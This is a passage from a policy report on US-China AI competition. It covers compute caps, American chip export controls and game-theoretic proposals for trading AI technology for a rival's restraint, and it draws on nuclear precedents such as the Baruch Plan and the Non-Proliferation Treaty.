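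Published advice can also be wrong. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, derived from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer still following it at 2023 levels of compute would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the corrected rule of 2022. A state that received the transformer and followed the 2020 rule would therefore have wasted most of its chips' computing power, even though it had the right design.

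Training data can matter as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study claiming that a carefully selected data set made training ten times more efficient, although most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. Engineering also matters, because large training runs depend on software that divides the work among thousands of chips, and some programs save time and energy without reducing the number of calculations.

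The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated in a 2025 proposal that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. A state that hires some of them from its rival acquires unpublished methods along with their labour. Competing for skilled people is therefore partly competing for algorithms, even though a sharing agreement would treat the two as separate.

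The leading companies would probably resist giving up this knowledge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing what was behind the acceleration might hand others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A government could order such a company to publish its code, but ordering its staff to explain everything they had learned would be much harder.

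A sharing agreement would therefore narrow the leader's advantage by less than the worked example implies. That might make the agreement easier for Washington to accept, but it would also give Beijing reason to suspect that the United States had published the code and withheld the important part.

### Capping compute and research together

MIRI's proposal takes the opposite approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits compute and restricts research on algorithms. It aims to delay superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at every mental task), possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using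 principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

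Scher and colleagues think that a cap on compute alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms would let developers do more within it. They rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a laboratory could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the upper limit. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations, small enough to escape monitoring, could reach a capability that once took 10^24 operations. The table shows how much these times depend on the speed of algorithmic progress.

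| Efficiency gain per year | Basis for the figure | Years until 10^22 operations do the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Upper limit for very small models, from Gundlach and colleagues | 11 |
| 2.1 times | Overall estimate by Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 |
| 3 times | Estimate that Scher and colleagues use | 4.2 |
| 5 times | One estimate for LLaMA models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.9 |

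If many gains depend on scale, as the Gundlach study indicates, a cap would last longer than Scher and colleagues expect, because it would also slow the discovery of new algorithms. But the lowest figure in the table comes from models far smaller than either threshold, so it is probably too optimistic. The range also leaves out sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about entirely different kinds of AI that need much less compute than current models.

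These are reasons to restrict research, but also reasons not to publish it. If every new algorithm became public, anyone with a small cluster of chips could use it, so a fixed limit on compute would not work for long and the monitored threshold would have to keep falling.

The MIRI design has major drawbacks. The proposal acknowledges that it would give up useful AI capabilities, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and surrender the American lead. It also says that the political will for it did not exist in 2025. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. A government that considers the danger much smaller therefore has little reason to agree.

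Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder limit, under which AI companies would keep their chips but use fewer of them for research that makes models more capable. In their example, the share of compute for such research falls from 66% to 20%, and the largest share goes to serving customers. By Tadepalli's formula, this would slow software progress by about 42% if the research labour stayed the same, or by about 70% if AI systems did all the research on the same chips. Companies would record what they used each chip for, and Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Such a limit would slow the discovery of algorithms without banning research on any particular subject, but inspectors would need to know what chips are used for as well as how many there are.

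### American chip controls in late 2026

Rival states have no agreement to share AI technology or to restrict it, and they are already competing over chips on terms set by the United States. The United States has concentrated on advanced chips because China lacks them but has plenty of electricity.

The Nvidia H200 is close to the best chip that American companies can legally sell to China. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally refused licences for it. On 15 January BIS began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Compute Law Blog puts the upper limits for case-by-case review at a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 21,000 on BIS's scale, on which the H200 scores about 16,000. BIS still turns down most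 applications to sell China anything faster.

The rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to test every licensed shipment before it leaves the United States. An exporter must also show that the processing power it ships under licence will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for domestic use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An arms-control treaty might contain a similar limit, but China did not agree to this one and the United States can change it at any time.

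National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its export controls in the early 2020s. Data centres there rented computing power to companies in China that could not buy the chips themselves. The chips were easy enough to count, but their location did not show who was using them to train models.

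A new American rule restricted this practice from 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a Chinese-headquartered company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The rule can also cover chips already abroad if the operator later starts serving such a customer.

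That limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak, 750 of them could complete a run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's upper limit, in 39 days. BIS allows Chinese companies to rent that much compute without a licence, though it is far too little to compete with the largest American laboratories. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

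It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese laboratories. The Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-to-one American advantage among the top laboratories already includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so losing those chips would widen the gap. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory that lost half of its research compute but kept all its researchers would improve its software about 27% more slowly. The actual loss may be smaller, because licences and rentals below the threshold leave Chinese companies with some access.

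The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority under existing law. But BIS now maintains that its controls have covered such rentals since 2023.

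China can make its own chips instead, but Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. Under existing rules, a foreign manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is subject to American controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. As foreign supplies shrink, Chinese laboratories have more reason to buy from Huawei, and their purchases give it money to expand.

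Because chip factories take years to build, the American advantage in compute will probably last for years. This makes the contest more predictable, as supporters of the limit hope. It also means China would agree to compete only where it expects to stay behind, and would give up the chance of a secret algorithm making up the difference.

### Equal algorithms and Taiwan

If rivals had the same algorithms, the outcome would depend much more on chips, and each side would have more reason to deny them to the other. In the worked example, a blockade that cut B's compute from 2 to 1 would double A's lead from 5:1 to 10:1, and B could no longer hope to recover through a better method of its own.

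This matters most in Taiwan, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as central to the production of AI chips. They want the United States to make more of these chips at home. They aim their proposed chip restrictions at terrorists and small hostile states, and expect the major powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. Such threats are credible partly because data centres are large and easy to find, which also makes them easy to count. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a state's pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt its rivals to act before it is too late.

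A complete ban on chip sales to China could add to that temptation. As long as China can buy or rent chips made in Taiwan, a war that stopped production there would hurt both countries' AI industries. If China had no access to those chips, most of the damage would fall on the United States and its allies, and Beijing would have one less reason to avoid a war. This is only one consideration among many, since a war over Taiwan would do China great harm in other ways and its claim to the island is much older than the AI race. American policy is also not a complete ban, and the H200 licences and the rentals below the November threshold still give Chinese companies some interest in keeping Taiwan's factories running.

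## Can a leading state trade technology for a rival's restraint?

A follower that expects to stay behind in chips has little reason to accept rules that keep it there, unless the leader offers something in return, such as technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up trying to reach transformative AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs. The version hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, is a preliminary draft.

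### How the race works

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. The leader starts ahead by some number of discoveries, called the gap. The research may be done by a government itself or by companies whose work it can access more easily than its rival can, for example because it controls their exports. The model is divided into periods, each with the same four steps.

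1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability *ν* and, separately, causes a failure with probability *φ*.
3. Both states learn whether anyone has reached transformative AI. If so, the race is over.
4. Otherwise the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to hand over, from nothing to all of it.

A failure can be an accident, a misuse of the technology or a destabilising effect on world politics. Each state loses *λ* from a failure, whichever state caused it. Knowledge that the follower receives from the leader carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it out.

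Only a discovery beyond what either state knows can turn out to be transformative AI, and each such discovery does so with probability *θ*, so neither state knows how long the race will last. A lucky follower can also overtake an unlucky leader.

Each discovery is permanently worth *α* per period. If both states have it, each gets *α*/2, and if only one does, it gets all of *α*. The first state to reach transformative AI also receives a prize *τ* in every later period, while the other state loses *κ*. A discount factor *δ* makes later payoffs count for less.

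### The pact

Suppose the leader has made ten discoveries and the follower eight. Under the pact, when the leader makes its eleventh discovery, it shares the ninth with the follower, so the gap stays at two. The follower does no research. If the leader fails to share or the follower does research, both return to racing permanently. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that last discovery and the pact ends.

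The leader gains the certainty of winning, and the follower gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader experiments and the follower does not repeat its mistakes.

The leader could instead pay the follower in cash and keep its discoveries to itself. That works in some cases, including a few in which sharing does not. But the gap then grows with every discovery, so the leader has less to fear from a race. Suppose the follower would give up without payment once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. Knowing this, the follower does better to start racing at four behind, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, so it stops paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal can collapse before it begins. A single large payment is no better, since the follower can take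 the money and race anyway.

Cash payments are most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Sharing avoids this failure because it keeps the gap between leader and follower the same, so the follower's threat to race is as strong after ten years as on the first day. This is the main argument for sharing in *The IAEA Solution*. But the danger of a race lasts as long as the threat does. Stafford and Trager accept that a cash deal, if it held, would be safer against unexpected events, because the growing gap would make a new race steadily less likely.

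### How far behind the follower can be

Stafford and Trager use the term "Hopeless Laggard" effect for the idea that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. They find that the effect holds only when ordinary discoveries are not worth too much. Their main example illustrates this condition with a discount factor of 0.95, a discovery chance of 0.4, a breakthrough chance of 0.1, an expected failure cost of 0.25 for each state that does research, a prize of 1 and a loss of 4.

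A follower that is too far behind to win can still profit from its own discoveries. Each discovery brings it *α*/2 per period from the next period on, worth 9.5*α* in total at this discount rate. Since it makes a discovery in 40% of periods, its research earns 3.8*α* per period. The research costs 1.25, including the expected cost of its own failures. A very distant follower therefore gives up research if *α* is below about 0.33.

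If *α* is between 0.33 and 0.50, the follower would keep racing, but the leader is willing to share its discoveries however large the gap becomes, because it wants to avoid the follower's failures. If *α* is above 0.50, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and put up with the failures of a rival that cannot catch up. In that case, a very large gap leads to a race that neither side abandons.

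The paper's example sets *α* at 0.9, well above this limit. In each period of the pact, the follower has a 36% chance of receiving an ordinary discovery, worth 8.55 to it in total, and a 4% chance of losing the race for good, which would lower its payoff by 76. After subtracting 0.25 for the leader's failures, the follower loses about 0.2 per period on average. That adds up to 2.4 over the pact's expected life, so the follower will accept the pact only if a race would be worse.

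The leader is most tempted to break the pact just after a discovery. Sharing then leaves it 8.55 worse off, because it must split a benefit it could have kept. The totals below come from solving the model with these numbers, and they exclude what each side would gain from its existing knowledge if nothing else changed.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower: pact / race | Leader: share / withhold and race | Result |
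|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 26.8 / 23.7 | Follower defects |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 26.8 / 26.0 | Both keep the pact |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 26.8 / 27.3 | Leader defects |

With a gap of 1 between leader and follower, the follower has more than a one-in-three chance of winning and would rather race. With a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it no longer needs to trade technology for the follower's restraint. Both sides want the trade only when the gap is 2, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect.

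High stakes make this pact possible. If the harm from losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the follower accepts whatever the gap between them, but the leader always refuses because it has little to fear from losing. A leader shares technology to protect itself against defeat, so it must see defeat as both possible and serious.

The range is also narrow. If *α* rises from 0.9 to 1.1, no gap satisfies both sides. The same happens if *α* stays at 0.9 and the discovery chance doubles to 0.8, because the follower then prefers to race at a gap of 2 and the leader still refuses at 3. Faster research could therefore break a working pact. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has nearly doubled suggests this could happen within a year or so.

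It is hard to say where the United States and China would fall. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the gap. In the example, a gap of two discoveries represents an average of five periods of research. If a period is a month, the gap is five months, slightly less than Epoch AI's average estimate of seven, but a monthly discount factor of 0.95 means that each government values a benefit a year away at only 54% of the same benefit today. If a period is a year, the discounting is more reasonable, but the gap is five years.

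Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, the current situation looks more like a gap of 1, where the leader would make a deal but the follower would not. President Trump has said he will not share America's lead, which suggests that the United States would not make a deal either.

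### When one side cannot see the other

In the basic model each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also tested two versions in which one of them cannot.

In the version called Hidden Research, the leader cannot tell whether the follower is doing research. The follower can keep receiving the leader's discoveries while secretly trying to overtake it, so cheating never leaves the follower further behind than it began. However, the follower cannot benefit from a secret discovery until it starts working openly, and any failure it causes reveals the research. For some parameter values the follower would cheat, and a leader that expects this does not share in the first place. The pact survives if transformative AI is likely to take many periods, or if failures are likely or severe, because secret research is then not worthwhile for the follower.

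Much depends on failures being visible, and an experiment that goes wrong inside a closed data centre might never come to light. Stafford and Trager answer that, for some parameter values, the follower would comply even if secret research could never cause a failure. It would have to pay for that research, whereas it gets the leader's older discoveries free. This argument is more convincing for a small state than for China, which can easily afford the research and may care more about the final prize.

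In the Hidden Discoveries version, the follower cannot see whether the leader has found anything. The leader can no longer promise to share after every discovery, so it hands over one every *K* periods, and the gap between them changes over time. If *K* is 3 and the discovery chance is 0.4, the leader has a 22% chance of finding nothing between two transfers, which would shrink the gap by one. If the gap closes, the leader has nothing to hand over, and the pact ends because the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Even so, the pact can work if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are in a middle range, and each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

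Stafford and Trager expected that a leader could hide discoveries only by keeping them out of commercial products, and would lose money by doing so. That safeguard is weaker in 2026 because leading American companies keep their strongest models in-house for months and use them for research, so a hidden discovery can speed up the next one without reaching a customer. Their paper also has no model in which both sides' actions are hidden at once, which would be closer to the position of two rival governments.

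### What the follower gives up

In the model, a follower that has done no research for years can start again at full speed. Real laboratories would have closed or shrunk by then, and many of their researchers would have moved, some perhaps to the leader. The longer the follower complied, the less the leader would need to fear a race, and the pact would begin to fail for the same reason as cash payments. To prevent this, the agreement would have to let the follower keep researchers and chips in reserve, which it could also use to cheat. American chip controls have the opposite effect from such a reserve, since they weaken China's ability to race and with it any reason for Washington to share.

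The follower also gives up its chance of winning the AI race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could reduce this loss by agreeing in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A state might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But the winner would have no incentive to keep its word.

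Such a promise could also undermine a technology-sharing pact. If both sides make it, losing the race does less harm to each, and in the example the leader then stops sharing. A promise by the leader alone works better. If the follower's loss falls to 1 and the leader's stays at 4, both sides keep the pact at gaps of 1 and 2, ignoring what the leader gives up by making the promise. But the threat of a new race, which enforces the rest of the pact, cannot enforce the leader's promise, because the promise comes due only after the race is over.

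In the model, the leader can keep sharing until transformative AI arrives only because it cannot predict when that will happen. Each new discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough. If the leader knew the breakthrough was two discoveries away, it would have good reason to stop sharing at once. A follower that expected this would start racing earlier, and the pact could collapse in the same way as the cash deal.

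The two states would also need to agree on what counts as a discovery. In the model, every discovery has the same value and benefits both sides equally. Real advances vary enormously in value, and many work better with more compute, so an American company would often gain more from a shared method than a Chinese company would. Stafford and Trager leave the problem open but suggest two rules. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose named milestones on a schedule. A date is easier to agree on, because nobody has to judge how important each item is. Neither rule would ensure that the leader passed on the practical skill that makes published code useful.

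The hardest problem may be deciding what the follower must stop doing. The model contains one line of research, and any step along it could be the breakthrough, so the follower gives up all of it. Stafford and Trager think a real agreement could allow research in related areas, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits civilian nuclear work. Permitted and prohibited work are harder to separate in general-purpose AI, since a better commercial model may also be better at AI research. To be sure that China was not pursuing transformative AI, the United States would probably have to ask DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and their competitors to stop nearly all their work on new general models. In return, they would receive American methods that were already several months old.

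### What the follower would get anyway

The follower in this model learns from the leader only if the leader chooses to share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge without any agreement. In Gan's illustrative scenario, diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the progress of a follower six months behind. These figures are not measurements, but distillation and published research do carry a good deal of American know-how to China.

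If diffusion is anywhere near that strong, the leader has much less to offer. It also cannot punish cheating as severely, because a follower that breaks the pact keeps learning through diffusion. The leader would have to stop the leaks before it could trade its knowledge for restraint. But a leader that cannot stop them loses little by sharing what its rival will soon have anyway.

Gan also gives a reason to doubt that a constant gap keeps a pact stable. In the scenario, both countries pause work on stronger models while their chip stocks keep growing. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, even though the capability gap had not changed. The leader in Stafford and Trager's pact does not pause, so these times do not apply directly. But their model leaves out compute, and a follower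 with more chips could restart the race from a stronger position than the gap alone suggests.

Rivals may sometimes hold back without getting anything in return. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can race, slow down or stop at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the stronger company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

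Suppose that racing side by side would raise each company's profits by 20% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the companies could advance AI. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and both companies do better by slowing to the pace of that research if the risk is above 10% a year. They may still race, however. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

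The failures in Stafford and Trager's model are much milder. Each one does a fixed amount of harm and the game continues, which is one reason the leading state has to offer its rival something. If Washington and Beijing both came to fear a disaster that neither would survive, the United States might not need to offer China anything in return for restraint. Each government would still need to know what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

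### Sharing access, income or chips instead

A leader that does not want to give away its methods could offer other benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide these into the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the income. They write mainly about poorer countries but also consider rivals. A credible promise of benefits could make a state less likely to enter the race by making it less harmful to lose. They warn that sharing particular technologies could have the opposite effect by bringing the follower closer to winning.

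*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason for caution about narrowing the gap. In its model, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The pact in *The IAEA Solution* partly avoids both dangers because it keeps the follower the same distance behind.

Access to AI models is the easiest benefit to control, because the developer keeps the weights and methods, can refuse dangerous requests, and can cut a customer off. Offering it to China would be a real concession. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not list China among the countries where they offered their models, according to Dennis and colleagues.

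Because the leader would control access, a state that closed its own laboratories and relied on American models could be cut off overnight, as all of Anthropic's customers were from Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be worse off when they stop than if it had never received them. The follower also learns less from access to models than from shared methods. Stafford and Trager mention access as another form of compensation. In their model it would probably work much like cash, with the gap between the two states growing and the follower's threat fading. But distillation makes access more valuable to China, which gives American companies more reason to refuse it.

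A share of the income would be more flexible, since the follower could spend it on anything. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues describe, would have AI companies pledge, before anyone knows which of them will profit, to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Governments could do something similar through taxes, but their record on such commitments is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. A rival would have even less reason to expect payment, and it would have no court to turn to if the payments stopped.

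Chips are what China has actually sought. Unlike cash or access, they would strengthen China's ability to race, so the threat of racing that underlies the pact would not fade. They could also bring China close enough to the leader that it would prefer to race. If the leader supplied the chips gradually, it would keep some control because it could stop future deliveries, but it could not take back chips it had already sent.

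At the first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted US chip controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which it would have eased those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Carnegie argues that it should reject such a deal again. The deal would require less of China than Stafford and Trager's pact, since China could meet safety standards and still race to develop AI.

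*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes leaving export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. That would remove most of what the United States could trade. The summit in late September 2026 produced no exchange of technology for restraint. VOA reports that the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up the AI incident channel.

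## What happened when nuclear powers offered to share or limit their technology?

The closest precedents for sharing technology in exchange for restraint come from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. From 1953 the United States shared civilian nuclear technology widely and demanded little in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 linked such help to a promise not to build bombs, and most countries accepted.

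### The Baruch Plan, 1946

American officials were considering sharing nuclear knowledge before they had a working bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a 1944 memorandum by two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush and Conant thought other countries could catch up within four years, and they recommended sharing the science and keeping only manufacturing and military details secret. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the departing Secretary of War, suggested something close to a technology-sharing pact. The Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, while the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Stimson proposed no inspections or penalties, and some who heard the idea thought he wanted to give Moscow the bomb itself.

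In March 1946 a State Department committee produced a much more detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report, drafted by consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspection alone could not work between rivals. It proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. States could still run nuclear power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials, factories and bombs in phases.

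President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it harsher. He announced it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan with the steps in the opposite order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
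|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet nuclear resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Oversight | A UN agency runs dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | Two UN committees under the Security Council |
| Punishment | Swift and international, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto stays |

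Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted Moscow to reveal both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, bomb factories and bombers. Washington could then have abandoned the plan after losing little and learning a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. War on the Rocks describes the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, since every other country would have given up the right to build a bomb in exchange for a promise that America would disarm later.

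The survey could also have shown American bombers where to strike. Any inspection carries some of this risk. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of an inspector who comes to a naval base to look at a battleship and may see much else on the way.

The Soviet plan moved the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably tell whether Moscow was building some. American forces had shrunk since the war, and officials counted on the bomb to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe. Historians think Moscow didn't expect Washington to accept the proposal and made it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

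Smaller steps would not have solved the problem, because the United States could reverse its concession by rebuilding the bombs it had dismantled, but the Soviet Union could not take back information about where its uranium was. The negotiators argued instead about the Security Council veto, which mattered much less. As Wallace pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Council's rules were.

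### How the plan won support and why it failed

Such a radical proposal became American policy because people supported it for different reasons. The public feared another war, this time with atomic weapons, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control. Some officials concerned mainly with national power backed it because they expected the negotiations to be popular at home and could blame Moscow if the talks failed. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy within the State Department.

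This support weakened after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and by the middle of the year the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission lasted until 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

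Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. After August 1945 Stalin was determined to have a bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Many American officials saw no need for concessions because they expected their monopoly to last a long time. Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, usually predicted 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves began giving that figure.

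Secrecy made such mistakes hard to correct. Groves was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and few people knew enough about it to question it. Officials did not know how strong their own side was. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

The Americans thought the Soviet Union was too far behind to matter, and Stalin thought he could catch up, so a bargain of the kind that Stafford and Trager model was unlikely.

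The Soviet Union got some American knowledge without promising anything. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of how it had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost of the project and show scientists what they were free to discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The report indicated which methods might work, and its omissions indicated which probably would not.

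Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone build a bomb. Scientists replied that the basic science was already public and that the real obstacles were industrial skill and money. The Soviet programme supports their view, as it still took four years of enormous effort to build a bomb after the Smyth Report appeared.

### Atoms for Peace, 1953

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, known as "Atoms for Peace", in a speech to the United Nations. The United States would keep its weapons and help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and research. It then supplied research reactors and fuel, trained foreign scientists and declassified much technical work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, with far less power than the agency the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had proposed.

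India's case shows how civilian help could reach a weapons programme. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not require international inspection. The reactor started up in 1960.

CIRUS ran on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium inside a reactor. Because plutonium is a different chemical element from uranium, a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel. Making a bomb this way avoids isotope separation, the very difficult job of sorting one form of uranium from another. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that this advantage could have made a plutonium bomb attractive to several countries in 1940, including Germany.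 India built its own separation plant in the 1960s, using a process that the United States had declassified. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS and described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The reactor, heavy water, chemical process and training all had civilian uses, and India might have kept to them if its region had been safer. But India lost a border war with China in 1962, and when China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, India already had much of what it needed to build one.

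After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their restrictions. Suppliers could refuse to provide new equipment, but they could not take back what Indian scientists had learned. The United States eventually resumed its help. The Rising Powers Initiative lists American nuclear cooperation with India from 2001 to 2008 among the cases in Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*. It also lists American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986.

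### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they could receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

The inspections, called *safeguards*, work like an audit. A government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then take measurements, fit seals and cameras, and compare the results with the government's records. They check whether enough material is missing to make a bomb, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The five recognised nuclear states do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

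Nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Stafford and Trager count only nine countries that have them, although about 40 could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. North Korea is the only country to have signed the treaty and then built a bomb, though others, such as Iraq and Libya, secretly tried.

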